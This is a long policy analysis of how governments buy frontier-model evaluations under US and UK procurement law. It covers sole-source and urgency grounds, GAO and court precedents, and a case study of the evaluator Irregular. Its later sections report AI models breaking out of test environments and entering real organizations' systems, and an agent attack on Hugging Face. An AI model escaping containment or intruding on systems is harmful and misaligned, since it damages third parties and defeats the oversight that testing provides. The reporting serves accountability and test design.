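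Simplified procedures can also cover much larger commercial purchases. National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) reports that a rule proposed in September would direct officers to use them for commercial purchases up to $9 million. NIST used simplified procedures for its chemistry and biology agreements, which had a $3 million ceiling, presumably because it regarded the work as a commercial service. HigherGov (2025) also lists NIST's cyber order as a "Commercial Item". An autonomy contract would probably be treated the same way. Simplified procedures do not necessarily reduce competition, since NIST used them to make five awards. For a sole-source commercial purchase above $350,000, an officer has traditionally still needed a written justification and approval at much the same levels.

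### What a rival can challenge

A rival that thinks it could do the work can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress that reviews contract disputes. The rival normally has ten days to file after learning the grounds for its protest. GAO decides whether the justification gives reasonable grounds for the award and whether the record supports them, but it doesn't make the choice again. The contracting agency may lose if it got its facts wrong, set requirements beyond its needs that only one supplier could meet, or created the need for a sole-source award by failing to plan.

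The rival also has to show that it was a real alternative. If it ignored the notice of intent, or sent a brochure that didn't explain how it would do the job, GAO will usually side with the agency. An evaluator answering a notice about autonomy would therefore want to state how many private tasks it has, how it obtained its human baselines and when it could start.

The rival must first be entitled to protest. GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026) shows how this requirement can prevent any review of a justification. The Defense Information Systems Agency gave Amazon Web Services an order worth about $75.7 million to move a Navy command's computing to a new cloud system. G2 Ops, a small Virginia company that was operating the old system, protested.

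After market research from June 2024 to April 2025, the agency wrote in its justification that only Amazon could make the move without operational risk. It said that using another cloud provider would cost an estimated $75 million and take at least 36 months longer. This is far more specific than DSIT's "technical reasons", so a competitor could dispute the cost or the delay. G2 Ops disputed the conclusion, arguing that it could make the move at lower risk and cost because it was already doing the work and knew the system's configuration.

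GAO dismissed that part of G2 Ops's protest without deciding who was right. The agency had placed the order under a contract vehicle that G2 Ops did not hold, so G2 Ops could not have received the order. GAO had applied the same rule in a September 2025 decision about a company called Inkit.

The same would happen to METR if NIST placed a sole-source autonomy order under CAPSS, the contract vehicle it used for cyber tasks. METR is not one of the three CAPSS holders, even though it might have the best tasks in the country. The two holders that lost out would have little recourse either, because GAO generally hears protests about civilian agencies' orders under such vehicles only above $10 million, far more than NIST's cyber order was worth.

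This could become more common. *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* explains that the September proposals continue a push toward existing contract vehicles. Agencies would first have to use contracts that the White House designates as "required use", and then consider other existing ones. A specialist evaluator outside those vehicles would lose its chance to bid and therefore its standing to object.

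G2 Ops' other argument concerned the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program, which funds small companies to develop new technology. An agency that later wants that technology should, where practicable, buy it from the company that developed it, and can do so "without further justification". If a start-up evaluator built an autonomy suite with this funding, NIST could buy further work on the suite without showing that nobody else could test for autonomy.

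GAO rejected the argument because the Navy did not want the technology G2 Ops had developed. GAO had similarly held in *PublicRelay* (2023) that the preference applies only when the agency seeks the specific technology the company developed. The start-up therefore could not insist on a contract if NIST wanted a different suite. METR could not use this route itself because it is a nonprofit.

A protest is also slow compared with a model test. GAO normally has 100 days to decide. G2 Ops filed on September 26, 2025, and got its decision on February 13, 2026, with a long government shutdown in between. A prompt protest can suspend a contract until GAO decides, but the agency can override the suspension for urgent reasons. An evaluator that won its protest after a four-week test had ended might recover some of its costs, but another evaluator would already have done the test.

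### An invented example

The following agency, organizations and figures are invented. An agency in the Commerce Department wants to run a private suite of autonomy tasks, with human baselines, on a model that a developer will release in four weeks. It expects to pay $400,000 for the test and wants options to repeat it on two later models, so the contract could be worth $1.2 million. The advocate for competition would have to approve a justification at that value.

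Three organizations answer the agency's notice.

| Organization | Private tasks with human baselines | Access to the model | Cleared staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a nonprofit | 120, including sabotage and self-exfiltration | Yes | Yes |
| Birch, a defense contractor | None; could produce some in three months | No | Yes |
| Cedar, a start-up | 80, on software engineering and AI research | No | No |

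Alder tested two earlier models for the agency, and the technical staff would like to use it again. The agency can still do so after receiving three replies if Birch and Cedar cannot meet its real need, because Alder is then the only source. But the agency has to name Birch and Cedar in its justification and explain why they fall short.

Excluding Birch is easier to justify than excluding Cedar. Calibrating METR's HCAST suite took skilled people more than 1,500 hours, which is almost four weeks of full-time work for ten engineers, and Birch would have to write the tasks first. If the four-week deadline is genuine, Birch cannot do this test, and the agency still has to justify choosing Alder over Cedar.

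The agency writes that nobody else has Alder's tasks. This is true but proves little, because every private task suite is unique. The agency needs a reliable answer about what the model can do, and Cedar's 80 tasks might provide one for software engineering and AI research.

Cedar has no tasks for sabotage or self-exfiltration and could not write and calibrate any in time. The agency still has to ask whether Alder would let someone else run its tasks. If Alder refuses, or if a new team would need months to learn to run them, the only-one-source reason holds for this part of the test.

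**Existing access.** Alder has an agreement with the developer and Cedar does not. That shows only that Alder could start sooner, unless the developer refuses to give Cedar access. The agency should ask the developer and keep the answer on file. If the agency has its own access, as CAISI does with several developers, the contractor may not need any. Cedar could give its tasks and scoring software to government staff to run.

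If the developer refuses everyone except Alder, and the agency lacks its own access, Alder may be the only source. But the developer would then have chosen its own evaluator. The agency would have to consider how to remove this barrier to competition before it bought again, for example by negotiating access for any evaluator that met agreed security conditions.

**Cleared staff.** This reason fails in this example because Birch also has cleared staff. If Birch had not replied, the reason would hold only if the test itself required classified information, and writing software and training a small model do not. If only the final report will be classified, cleared government staff can write it from Cedar's results.

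The agency has already paid Alder to connect its suite to the government's computers, and Cedar would charge $150,000 for the same job. The agency can't use this duplicated cost to justify a sole-source award, because the follow-on rule does not cover services for a civilian agency.

The Pentagon could argue that competition wouldn't recover the duplicated cost of connecting Cedar, but it would have to estimate that cost and explain the estimate. Suppose the connection cost $150,000 and Cedar charged $350,000 a test against Alder's $400,000. Over three tests, Cedar's lower price would save $150,000, exactly enough to pay for the connection, and the argument would fail. The argument would be stronger if the Pentagon needed only one test, since Cedar would then cost $100,000 more than Alder, including the connection.

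The buyer also causes some of the duplicated cost. If the agency had bought the right to reuse the connecting software, it might have had to pay Cedar for only a few weeks' work to adapt it. In a study of federal AI purchases, GAO found that agencies were missing opportunities to learn from one another about contract terms on data rights and testing.

**Comparability with past results** is the best of the general reasons. A score from Cedar's suite would not show whether the new model is more capable than the two that Alder tested, and the agency may need to know that before it decides how worried to be. But if the developer still offers one of the older models, Cedar could run its suite on that model too, which would give the agency a rough way to compare the two sets of scores.

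A rough link may not be enough if the decision depends on a small difference. The agency then does need the same tasks, and has to ask again whether anyone else is allowed to run them. Comparability also loses value once new models solve nearly every old task, because the agency can then learn little from the trend about how much further the models could go.

The four-week deadline excludes Birch and puts Cedar under pressure, so the agency should explain why it has only four weeks. If the developer announced the model only this week, the agency did not cause the short deadline. If the agency knew about the release in January and published its notice in May, it planned poorly. Under the FAR, an agency can't use poor planning or an expiring budget to justify any exception to competition. This agency had already tested two earlier models, so it could have expected a third and arranged contracts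 before it knew the release date.

On these facts, the agency has a good case for buying the sabotage and self-exfiltration tests from Alder alone, but a weak case for buying the rest that way. It could hold a quick competition between Alder and Cedar for the software and research tests, and let others bid too. If it insists on a single contract for everything, only Alder can win, partly because of how the agency packaged the work. The agency would therefore need a reason to combine the tests, such as a planned test of whether a model does honest research when it has a chance to sabotage the work.

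A justification for the narrower award could be short. The agency might write that Alder has the only known human-baselined tasks for sabotage and self-exfiltration, that Birch and Cedar each confirmed they would need three months to produce any, that Alder declined to license its tasks, and that the developer gave four weeks' notice. A competitor could check each of those claims. Calling Alder "the leading organization in this field" would not justify skipping a competition, because that is a reason for Alder to win one.

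### Research centers that agencies can reach without competition

An agency that wants a long-term testing partner can use the exception for essential research capability, now at FAR 6.103-3. It must write a justification showing why the award is necessary to establish or maintain the capability, but it doesn't have to claim that nobody else could do the work.

METR and SecureBio are nonprofits, so this exception could in principle cover them as well as the FFRDCs that MITRE and RAND run. Irregular is a company, so it would not qualify. The exception would suit a contract to keep an autonomy team working for several years much better than a single four-week test, because the capability's survival would rarely depend on one test.

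Agencies do not always use this exception when they turn to an FFRDC. In September 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ordered research on biological and chemical threats from RAND's Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center for up to $1.7 million. HigherGov (2025) lists the reason for not competing the order as "Mobilization, Essential R&D". In February 2026, NIST placed an FFRDC order with MITRE for up to $1.8 million, which HigherGov (2026) lists under "Only One Source". The MITRE order is for the AIFAD project, but the entry does not explain the abbreviation, so the order may be unrelated to testing frontier models.

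If other agencies label FFRDC orders as NIST did, some of the money that the government's figures show as awarded on the only-one-source ground reflects long-standing relationships with research centers. That money is weak evidence of how many suppliers those agencies could have found.

An FFRDC order may not need a new justification. Under the FAR, an agency can justify the main contract once and then place orders under it for years, as long as the original justification adequately covers them. NIST nevertheless published a notice before its 2022 order for the AI advisory committee, giving other organizations a chance to reply. The order was to go to an FFRDC run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit.

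In that notice, NIST gave most of the usual reasons for using an FFRDC. It said the institute was used to handling confidential material, could do the work without a conflict of interest, and combined expertise in science, technology and policy. NIST added that private industry could not do the job on the timeline Congress had set.

The institute's freedom from conflicts of interest is a serious advantage when a committee may advise on companies that hire the usual consultants. But the tasks were to research topics, summarize meetings, prepare fact sheets and draft reports, which many organizations do. NIST wrote that no private company had the "total range of expertise", but that does not rule out universities, nonprofits or two firms working together. The institute may well have been the best choice, but the notice does not establish that it was the only one.

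For autonomy testing, the case for an FFRDC is better. Its sponsor expects it to avoid conflicts of interest and can give it access to sensitive government data and companies' trade secrets. Many of its staff already have clearances. A sponsoring agreement can last five years and be renewed, so the people who tested one model are more likely to be there for the next. A specialist evaluator that depends on developers for money or access would struggle to offer all of this.

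The drawback is that, without a rival offer, the agency cannot see what another team would have charged or how it would have designed the work. It can check the contractor's bills, because both the RAND and MITRE orders reimburse costs and add a fixed fee. Sponsors review their FFRDCs before renewing the agreements, but a review every five years is slow for a field where a good test can become too easy within a year.

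Long-term sponsorship also doesn't give an FFRDC the test tasks. An FFRDC with cleared staff but no autonomy suite would have had the same problem as Birch. It could have tested the model in four weeks only by borrowing Alder's tasks, and if Alder was willing to lend them, Cedar might have been able to run them too.

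## Urgency as a ground for skipping competition

An agency with four weeks to test a model might find it easier to argue that it has no time for a competition than to prove that only one evaluator can do the work. But urgency justifies skipping competition only for the work the emergency requires, and only if the agency could not have avoided the rush.

Under American law, urgency justifies limiting the number of suppliers an agency asks only if the United States would otherwise be "seriously injured". British law has no separate harm test, but the Procurement Act 2023 requires the services to be strictly necessary for reasons of "extreme and unavoidable urgency". The government's guidance, *Direct Award*, adds that the buyer must be unable to meet even the shortened time limits the Act allows for urgent tenders.

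| Element | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from delay | Serious injury to the United States | No separate test, but the services must be strictly necessary |
| Cause | Not a lack of advance planning | Not the buyer's act or omission, and not something it could have foreseen |
| Amount of work | What the urgent need requires | What the urgent need requires, and no wider use |
| Length | Until the agency can compete a replacement, and normally one year at most | No fixed limit, but not for the longer term |
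| Other suppliers | The agency must request offers from as many as practicable | The buyer may hold an informal competition |

Congress added the American one-year limit in 2008. It applies to contracts above the simplified acquisition threshold, and the head of the agency can waive it in exceptional circumstances.

The two systems differ most on foreseeable emergencies. An American agency that foresaw an emergency, prepared sensibly and still ran out of time may qualify, because the legal test is whether its officials planned. A British buyer in the same position may not, because it foresaw the event. For such emergencies, *Direct Award* points to a separate power in section 42 of the Act, which lets ministers make regulations permitting direct awards to protect life, health, public order or safety. The government expects them to use it rarely.

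### Advisers for Iraq

In 2004 the Pentagon wanted 50 to 75 people of Iraqi background, fluent in English and in Arabic or Kurdish, to advise Iraqi ministries and local councils. It wanted them in place before Iraq's elections in January 2005. On December 3, 2004, the Air Force, citing urgency, awarded Operational Support Services (OSS) a contract for this work without competition, worth about $10.7 million. In July 2005 it cited urgency again to award OSS a second contract, worth about $35.5 million, which raised the number of advisers to 200 and ran until July 2006. Two rivals protested, and GAO's *WorldWide Language Resources, Inc.; SOS International Ltd* (2005) ruled for them on both contracts, for different reasons.

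The first contract failed because of bad planning. A Pentagon official began describing the work in mid-August 2004 and took it to an Air Force center for environmental projects. The center tried to hire the advisers under an existing contract for services such as pollution prevention and military housing. It asked the holders of that contract for offers on October 27 but canceled the plan in early November, when its contracting director decided the work did not fit the contract. He wrote that no one had "really stopped for a sanity check". The squadron that took over on November 10 had about three weeks and thought a competition would delay the work by at least four to six months.

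GAO accepted that the squadron was short of time and that planning need not be perfect. But the Air Force and the Pentagon had lost two to three months on an idea that was unreasonable on its face, and that mistake led directly to the sole-source award. GAO therefore judged the conduct of everyone involved in the purchase, not only the office that signed the contract. If an agency's technical staff knew a model's release date for two months before telling the contracting officer, the agency could hardly justify a sole-source award by saying the officer had only just found out.

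The Air Force lost on the second contract because it had not considered any other firm. The contracting officer testified that the Pentagon official had considered others, but the official denied this in his own testimony. Commanders in Iraq had asked for more advisers at least four months before the deadline, a deadline the Pentagon called "arbitrary". The Air Force also argued that the two rivals mainly supplied linguists, but so did OSS before its first contract, and like the rivals, it had never supplied such advisers.

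GAO has allowed agencies to approach a single firm in an emergency, but only after they considered other firms and had good reasons to exclude them. A later decision, reproduced on the federal contracting website Wifcon, applied this duty to the housing department, so it isn't limited to the military and would apply to NIST as well. Jackson Kelly's *Even in the Face of "Unusual and Compelling Urgency," Agencies Must Maximize* (2009) reaches the same conclusion from a dispute over portable toilets for the Army.

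By the time the rivals won, OSS's first contract had less than three weeks left, and GAO let it run out. For the second contract, GAO recommended that the Air Force either hold a competition or write a properly supported justification for not holding one. It also recommended that the Air Force pay the rivals' legal costs. An agency doesn't have to announce an urgent award in advance if waiting out the notice period would cause serious harm. The Air Force also failed to publish the first award on the official contracts website, and the rivals didn't learn of it for more than six months.

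### Focus groups in a pandemic

On February 27, 2020, British officials wanted to know within a day how people were reacting to the government's messages about Covid-19. Public First, an opinion research company, was already due to run focus groups that evening for another government job, so officials told it to ask about the virus instead. The work went on for months, and the Cabinet Office put the contract in writing only in June, with a start date of March 3, a term of six months and a maximum value of £840,000. The Good Law Project, a campaigning nonprofit, took the government to court.

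In *Good Law Project v Minister for the Cabinet Office*, O'Farrell (2021) put the burden of proof on the buyer. The case arose under the 2015 Regulations, whose urgency test closely resembles the present one. The buyer had to show that the urgency was extreme, that events it could neither foresee nor control had caused the urgency, and that it could not meet the time limits for a competition. The judge declined to second-guess whether the government needed focus groups. A court would probably give a government similar freedom to decide that it needs a model tested, but would look harder at whether it had run out of time.

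The government had good evidence on timing. The shortest open tender allowed 15 days for bids. The Cabinet Office also had a purchasing list for market research, the same type of list DSIT uses for AI. An official told O'Farrell that buying through it normally took six to eight weeks, and at least two weeks for a simple job with every document ready.

The length of the contract was harder to defend. Officials first proposed up to nine months and £2.5 million. A colleague in central procurement replied in April that the government should hold a tender if the need lasted beyond 12 weeks, and that doing so was "not a difficult thing". Later that month the procurement team said that Covid was "no longer unforeseen unfortunately". The Cabinet Office settled on six months, and O'Farrell accepted that.

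The Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court judge. In *Good Law Project v Minister for the Cabinet Office* (Burnett, Coulson and Carr, 2022), it thought that nobody could have known in early 2020 that a six-month contract was too long. A competition would have taken months. The government also paid Public First only for the work it ordered, about £564,000 in total, and could terminate the contract early in some circumstances. A buyer of urgent evaluations could copy those terms to limit the damage if it misjudges how long the emergency will last.

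Burnett and colleagues were generous about the scope of the work. By July 2020 Public First was running focus groups on Britain's departure from the European Union. The judges treated this as part of how the parties carried out the contract, which a competitor could have challenged separately as an improper change. A buyer would be unwise to rely on the same leniency today, because *Direct Award* limits an urgent contract to dealing with the emergency.

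The two courts disagreed about whether the government should have considered other suppliers. Public First's owners were friends of Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, who had strongly recommended the firm. O'Farrell did not think the friendship alone showed apparent bias, but she held that a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility of bias because nobody had considered another agency or recorded objective reasons for the choice. The Court of Appeal reversed her decision. Burnett and colleagues reasoned that if urgency justified going straight to one supplier, the government had no duty to compare it with others, and that judges should not invent a lighter set of procurement rules for emergencies. They also relied on an official's evidence, given after the event, about why each of the other agencies was unsuitable.

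An American agency could not have defended itself by arguing that it had no duty to consider other firms. It might still have won on these facts, because that official thought only two firms were capable and the government was using both, but it would have had to give those reasons in its written justification. British buyers now face a similar requirement in the transparency notice.

The Good Law Project had no commercial interest in the contract, and no competitor of Public First had complained. Burnett and colleagues wrote that the right of such outsiders to sue was "ripe for review". A campaign group that objects to an evaluator's contract may therefore find it harder to sue, leaving rival evaluators to bring any challenge.

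### A model offered days before release

Suppose a developer tells a government that it will release a new model in ten days and offers access for testing until then. Government staff can run most of the tests but want an outside team for one of them.

The government can make a respectable argument for urgency, because it did not choose the model's release date and cannot move it. A British buyer must allow at least ten days for bids even in an urgent tender, so the developer would release the model before anyone had read them. Delay could also do irreversible harm if the developer publishes the model's weights, since nobody could recall the copies if a test a month later found that the model can help design a nerve agent.

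The need to test unreleased models is recurring and foreseeable, which makes it harder to justify skipping competition on grounds of urgency. CAISI has already tested such models, as Edwards reports, and its agreements with developers exist partly so that it can test more.

The closest precedent is a Scottish case about road salt. The Scottish government bought de-icing salt without competition for two winters, and a rival supplier sued. As Burnett and colleagues recount it, the court accepted the first purchase because the emergency was unforeseeable, but rejected the second because the government had not heeded the previous winter's warnings. Officials knew enough to arrange a supply of salt, even though they could not predict which days would be icy. A government that has been through one rushed model test is in much the same position before the next one.

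Urgency is a poor ground for routine releases in Britain, and not much better in the United States, where an agency with a standing agreement would struggle to explain why it had no evaluator ready. The ground is stronger when something about the release is new. A company that has never dealt with the government might produce a frontier model, or a familiar developer's model might do so unexpectedly well on the first chemistry tests that the government needs specialists it has never needed before. An American agency could also have a good case if it had planned reasonably by competing an on-call contract, but the contractor was fully booked the week it was needed.

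An American agency still has to show serious injury, which depends on what the developer would do with the result. If a bad result would delay the release, testing late could do great harm. If the developer will release the model on the tenth day regardless, the agency may be able to test it a few weeks later under the same agreement. The agency would lose some warning time, but serious injury would be harder to show. It should ask the developer whether a bad result would delay the release, and keep a record of the answer.

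Even a strong case of urgency justifies skipping competition only for the test that can't wait. The hypothetical agency in the last section also wanted options to test two later models. Urgency could not justify those options, because the agency would have months to hold a competition for them.

DSIT would probably have been no safer claiming urgency for its direct awards in early 2024, because the government itself had decided to set up the institute and had chosen how soon to start testing.

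The evidence in the Public First case also suggests that buying through a purchasing list takes too long when the buyer has only ten days' notice. The buyer would need to have an evaluator under contract before the developer gives notice, as the European AI Office does for at least some of the risks it covers.

### An incident that needs investigating

Urgency is much easier to justify after an incident such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suppose a government wants independent investigators to find out what the agents did, whether any are still active and who else they may have reached. Every day of delay gives any active agents more time and makes it more likely that someone will overwrite the logs. The government did not cause the attack (unless the agents escaped from one of its own tests) and could not have known when it would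 happen.

The contract should still be small, covering only the work that can't wait for bids: securing the logs, reconstructing the attack and checking for other victims. A buyer could hire investigators for four weeks, pay them by the day, and use the same month to start preparing a competition for a year-long study of why agents cooperate in attacks.

An American agency would also have to contact more than one possible investigator. It could still choose one within a day by writing to four firms and asking which could start the next day and which had worked for OpenAI. If only one could start in time, the agency could hire that firm and include the other three replies in its justification. A British buyer could go straight to one firm, though *Direct Award* says that holding an informal competition does not weaken a buyer's right to use the urgency ground.

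The question about past work for OpenAI is a good reason to contact more than one firm even where the law doesn't require it. The firm that could start fastest may already know the developer's systems because the developer pays it to test them. That connection might be acceptable for a technical check, but it is awkward for an independent investigation. Writing to several firms gives the buyer a chance to find a qualified one with no ties to the developer.

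The urgency ground will get weaker with repetition here too. After July 2026, a government can hardly claim that attacks on companies by AI agents are unforeseeable, even if it can't predict which company or when. A British buyer that made no arrangements after the first attack could face the road-salt argument after the second. It might instead extend an existing evaluator's contract under the Act's separate rules for urgent changes, an option *Direct Award* recommends considering. Ministers could also use section 42, but the investigators would have to wait for the regulations to be drafted and made.

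### Bridge contracts and the Avella award

A bridge contract is a short uncompeted extension that keeps a supplier working until the buyer has completed a competition for the next contract. Buyers normally know from the first day when a contract will end, so they have usually caused any last-minute rush themselves. They are still tempted to call bridge contracts urgent, because a gap in service would do real damage.

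NIST's cyber order with Analygence, for example, was due to end on August 31, 2026. If NIST had started work on a replacement in July and run out of time, it could not have used urgency to keep Analygence on. It would have had a better case if it had chosen a new supplier by June and a rival's protest had then delayed the contract.

DSIT's June 2026 award to Avella Security, for support at the UK AI Security Institute, looks like a bridge contract. DSIT gave "immediate continuity" as its reason, which sounds like urgency, but it didn't name a legal ground in its description of the contract.

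The dates don't show whether DSIT relied on urgency. According to Osborne Clarke's *Direct awards get post-pandemic overhaul under the new UK Procurement Act*, urgent awards are exempt from the standstill, so a buyer relying on urgency can sign at once. An ordinary standstill would have ended on July 1, and DSIT published the details of the signed contract on July 6. DSIT may have waited for the standstill to end, as most other grounds would have required, or it may have signed earlier and published the details later.

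DSIT's October 2025 contract with Avella suggests another possible ground. In the notice that Stotles reproduces, DSIT cited paragraph 7 of Schedule 5 of the Procurement Act, which covers additional services from an existing supplier. The buyer must show that a new supplier's services would be different or incompatible, and would cause disproportionate technical difficulties in operation or maintenance. The examples in *Direct Award* are hand-held radios and engines for dockyard cranes. A different expert might have taught cyber security to DSIT's staff differently, but it is hard to see how that would have caused such technical difficulties.

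The notice also opens with "Single supplier - technical reasons", a different ground, set out in paragraph 6. TenderTracker's *Service of a cyber security expert (Amended)* (2026) dates the amended version June 29, 2026, eight months after the award.

Since DSIT first published the contract, its value has risen by enough to pay for exactly two more months at the original rate, which would extend the work to the end of March 2026. Such extensions are easy to agree to because the supplier is already in place and the sums are modest. The supplier also gains experience that rivals lack. Contracts Finder lists another contract with Avella, for £47,300, from July 20, 2026, to July 30, 2027. That is less than £4,000 a month, so it probably covers less work.

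DSIT had a sensible reason to want continuity in June, because the institute handles unreleased models and detailed findings about their capabilities, and a break in security support could expose both. But DSIT needed to explain what unexpected event had left it without a replacement, if it relied on urgency, or why another firm's work would have been incompatible, if it relied on paragraph 7 again. The phrase "immediate continuity" explains neither. One sentence would have been enough, for example that the winner of a new competition had withdrawn in May.

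Avella doesn't test models, so the award isn't evidence of how many evaluators there are. But an evaluator's contract could run out at an equally bad moment, with a test half finished. The buyer can prevent this by including an option to extend in the original competition, or by announcing there that it may buy more of the same work, as *Using your procurement as an enabler for future direct awards* describes. If it did neither, three extra weeks to finish the current test would be easier to defend than six months that also covered the next two models.

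## Irregular, an evaluator working for governments and developers

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Pattern Labs in Tel Aviv in 2023. Early the next year, DSIT hired it and four other firms for evaluation work without competition. Its contract soon grew to £293,151. By late 2026 the company, renamed Irregular, was testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and a mistake in its tests had let models from all four enter outside organizations' computer systems.

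The company changed its name to Irregular in September 2025, when it announced $80 million in funding. Irregular (2025) gave both its old and new names in its press release, as did Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised it on the deal. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that the money came in two rounds of about $30 million and $50 million, a few weeks apart.

DSIT's contract was worth less than half a percent of that sum, so it can't have mattered much financially. The award may have helped as a reference, since Irregular still mentions the British government when describing its work. But investors probably cared more about its work for developers. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes tests that OpenAI cited in the system cards (safety reports released with models) for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. It also mentions a white paper with Anthropic, a paper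 with RAND on preventing model theft, and a Google DeepMind study that used Irregular's testing platform.

It is unclear how much work Irregular has done for governments since 2024. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), Nevo said the company works with governments but didn't name any. He also said it had 50 employees.

### Four disclosures about one supplier

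On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during cyber tests. In all three cases, the models reached the internet from an Irregular test environment or while interacting with one, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies.

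OpenAI (2026) later reported that a model had broken into a real website during an Irregular test. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's systems, and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May.

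| Developer | Disclosure in 2026 | Outside organizations entered | Cause, according to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 | Three | A misunderstanding with Irregular |
| OpenAI | August 4 | One | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | August 5 | One | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | September 18 | Three | A bug in the test environment |

The number of organizations affected is probably lower than the table's total of eight, because Irregular has said that different models targeted the same website.

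Google had known since late July. It saw no need for a public announcement because the models did no damage, according to *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, an article by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 about The Guardian's reporting. The article wrongly connects Irregular with the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI treats that attack as a separate incident, in which its models escaped from a properly closed environment rather than using a connection someone had left open.

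### Irregular's account and the open disputes

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one test scenario. The firm's engineers invented a company for models to attack and missed a little-known real website with the same name. Internet access was on by mistake, and in a small fraction of runs models mistook the real site for their target. Irregular says that it fixed the problem before Anthropic's disclosure and made sure the affected parties knew. It also says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data.

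Lahav, the chief executive, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models. A government that asks for a test in the last ten days before a release would put an evaluator under similar pressure, so a buyer that wants a fast test should also pay for someone to check the setup.

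Anthropic's account doesn't fit the explanation of a single scenario. It describes three incidents, each in a different fictional scenario, and only one involved the matching name. In Google's case, too, the name explains only one of the three intrusions that Antena 3 describes. Irregular and Anthropic could both be right if the single fault was the open internet connection and it affected several scenarios. The difference matters to other customers because a faulty control on internet access could affect every test that relied on it, not just the one with a badly chosen name.

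The companies also describe the seriousness of the incidents differently. An Irregular spokesperson said there had been no "sophisticated cyber action", but Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, pointed out that Anthropic had described one of its models as going to "extensive lengths". Irregular has written that the incident showed nothing particularly notable about any model. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, however, Lahav said the models had made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

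The companies also disagree about blame. Meta blamed Irregular. Anthropic wrote that both companies could have checked the internet connections beforehand and watched the logs more closely. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reports that Irregular accepted part of the responsibility but also pointed to how its customers had set up their own software. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised questions about Meta's own containment and monitoring, so Meta may not be able to leave the matter to Irregular.

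None of these accounts gives the number of tests that ran with the wrong setting. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. Those figures count the times a model did something harmful with the connection. A customer deciding whether to trust its old results would also want to know how often the connection was open and nothing happened. In July, Anthropic was discussing with METR an independent review that would have access to all the transcripts and could provide some of this information.

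### One fault in several developers' tests

The incidents began in April, but nobody noticed until July 23, when the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to start reading through its old tests. By then, the same supplier's error had affected tests for four of the largest developers. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) observed that these events were largely one problem at one supplier, although people had been reading them as separate breakouts at separate companies.

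A shared fault could mislead a government more badly if it affected scores. Suppose one evaluator tests whether models from four developers can attack a simulated company network, and a programming error makes the last stage impossible to finish. All four developers would report that their models can't complete the attack. An official might take the four matching reports as confirmation, although they all depend on the same broken test. There is no sign that this happened at Irregular, but the possibility is a reason for a government to have at least one important result repeated on a second evaluator's tasks.

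A shared supplier can also spread a warning quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI on July 29. With four separate evaluators, each developer might have had to find its own fault, although the faults would probably have differed.

The public learned much more slowly, over seven weeks, partly because Irregular timed its report to follow its customers' announcements. That is normal courtesy toward a customer, but it would be a problem for a government relying on the same firm. In early August Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any other clients had been affected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, argues that a buyer should be able to find out months later whether its tests ran on a faulty setup. That requires the evaluator to record the software version and settings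 behind every run. A DSIT contract could also require the evaluator to report any fault within, say, two days, even if another customer's test revealed it.

Finding a replacement evaluator at short notice would have been hard in late July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23. The UK AI Security Institute stopped a set of its own on July 28, after models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the limits of a test. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access in that test, and it counted 19 events in all. Irregular had paused the affected tests by August 4. A government needing an urgent cyber evaluation that week would have found both a leading supplier and Britain's own testing team investigating their environments.

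Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the start-up Von, told CNBC that few organizations have the skill to do security testing at the highest level. According to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, he named Irregular, METR and Apollo Research. METR and Apollo don't specialize in cybersecurity, so neither is an obvious substitute for Irregular.

The 18 bids for DSIT's 2025 contract are a reason not to take Bhimireddy's short list too literally. Some of those bidders could presumably write cyber tasks, but to replace Irregular on an unreleased model, a firm would also need the developer's permission and an environment that could safely contain a model built to attack computers. After the summer of 2026, providing such an environment looks harder, even for established teams.

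### The case for having many clients

There is a good argument that an evaluator needs many clients to become competent. A firm that has tested only one developer's models can't easily tell whether a surprising result comes from the model or from the test. Irregular compares each new model with at least one other, and its staff see how several families of models behave in the same scenario. A government that hires Irregular gets experience that a government contract alone would take years to fund.

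More clients can also make an evaluator more independent. A firm with four similar customers could survive losing any of them, so it can risk offending one more easily than a firm that earns 90 percent of its income from a single developer.

However, having many clients didn't help Irregular find its own mistake, which a customer found by reviewing the transcripts. Working with many clients probably helps more with designing good attacks than with checking thousands of routine runs. Checking depends on staff time and on software that can pick out the few dangerous actions in a test made up entirely of simulated attacks.

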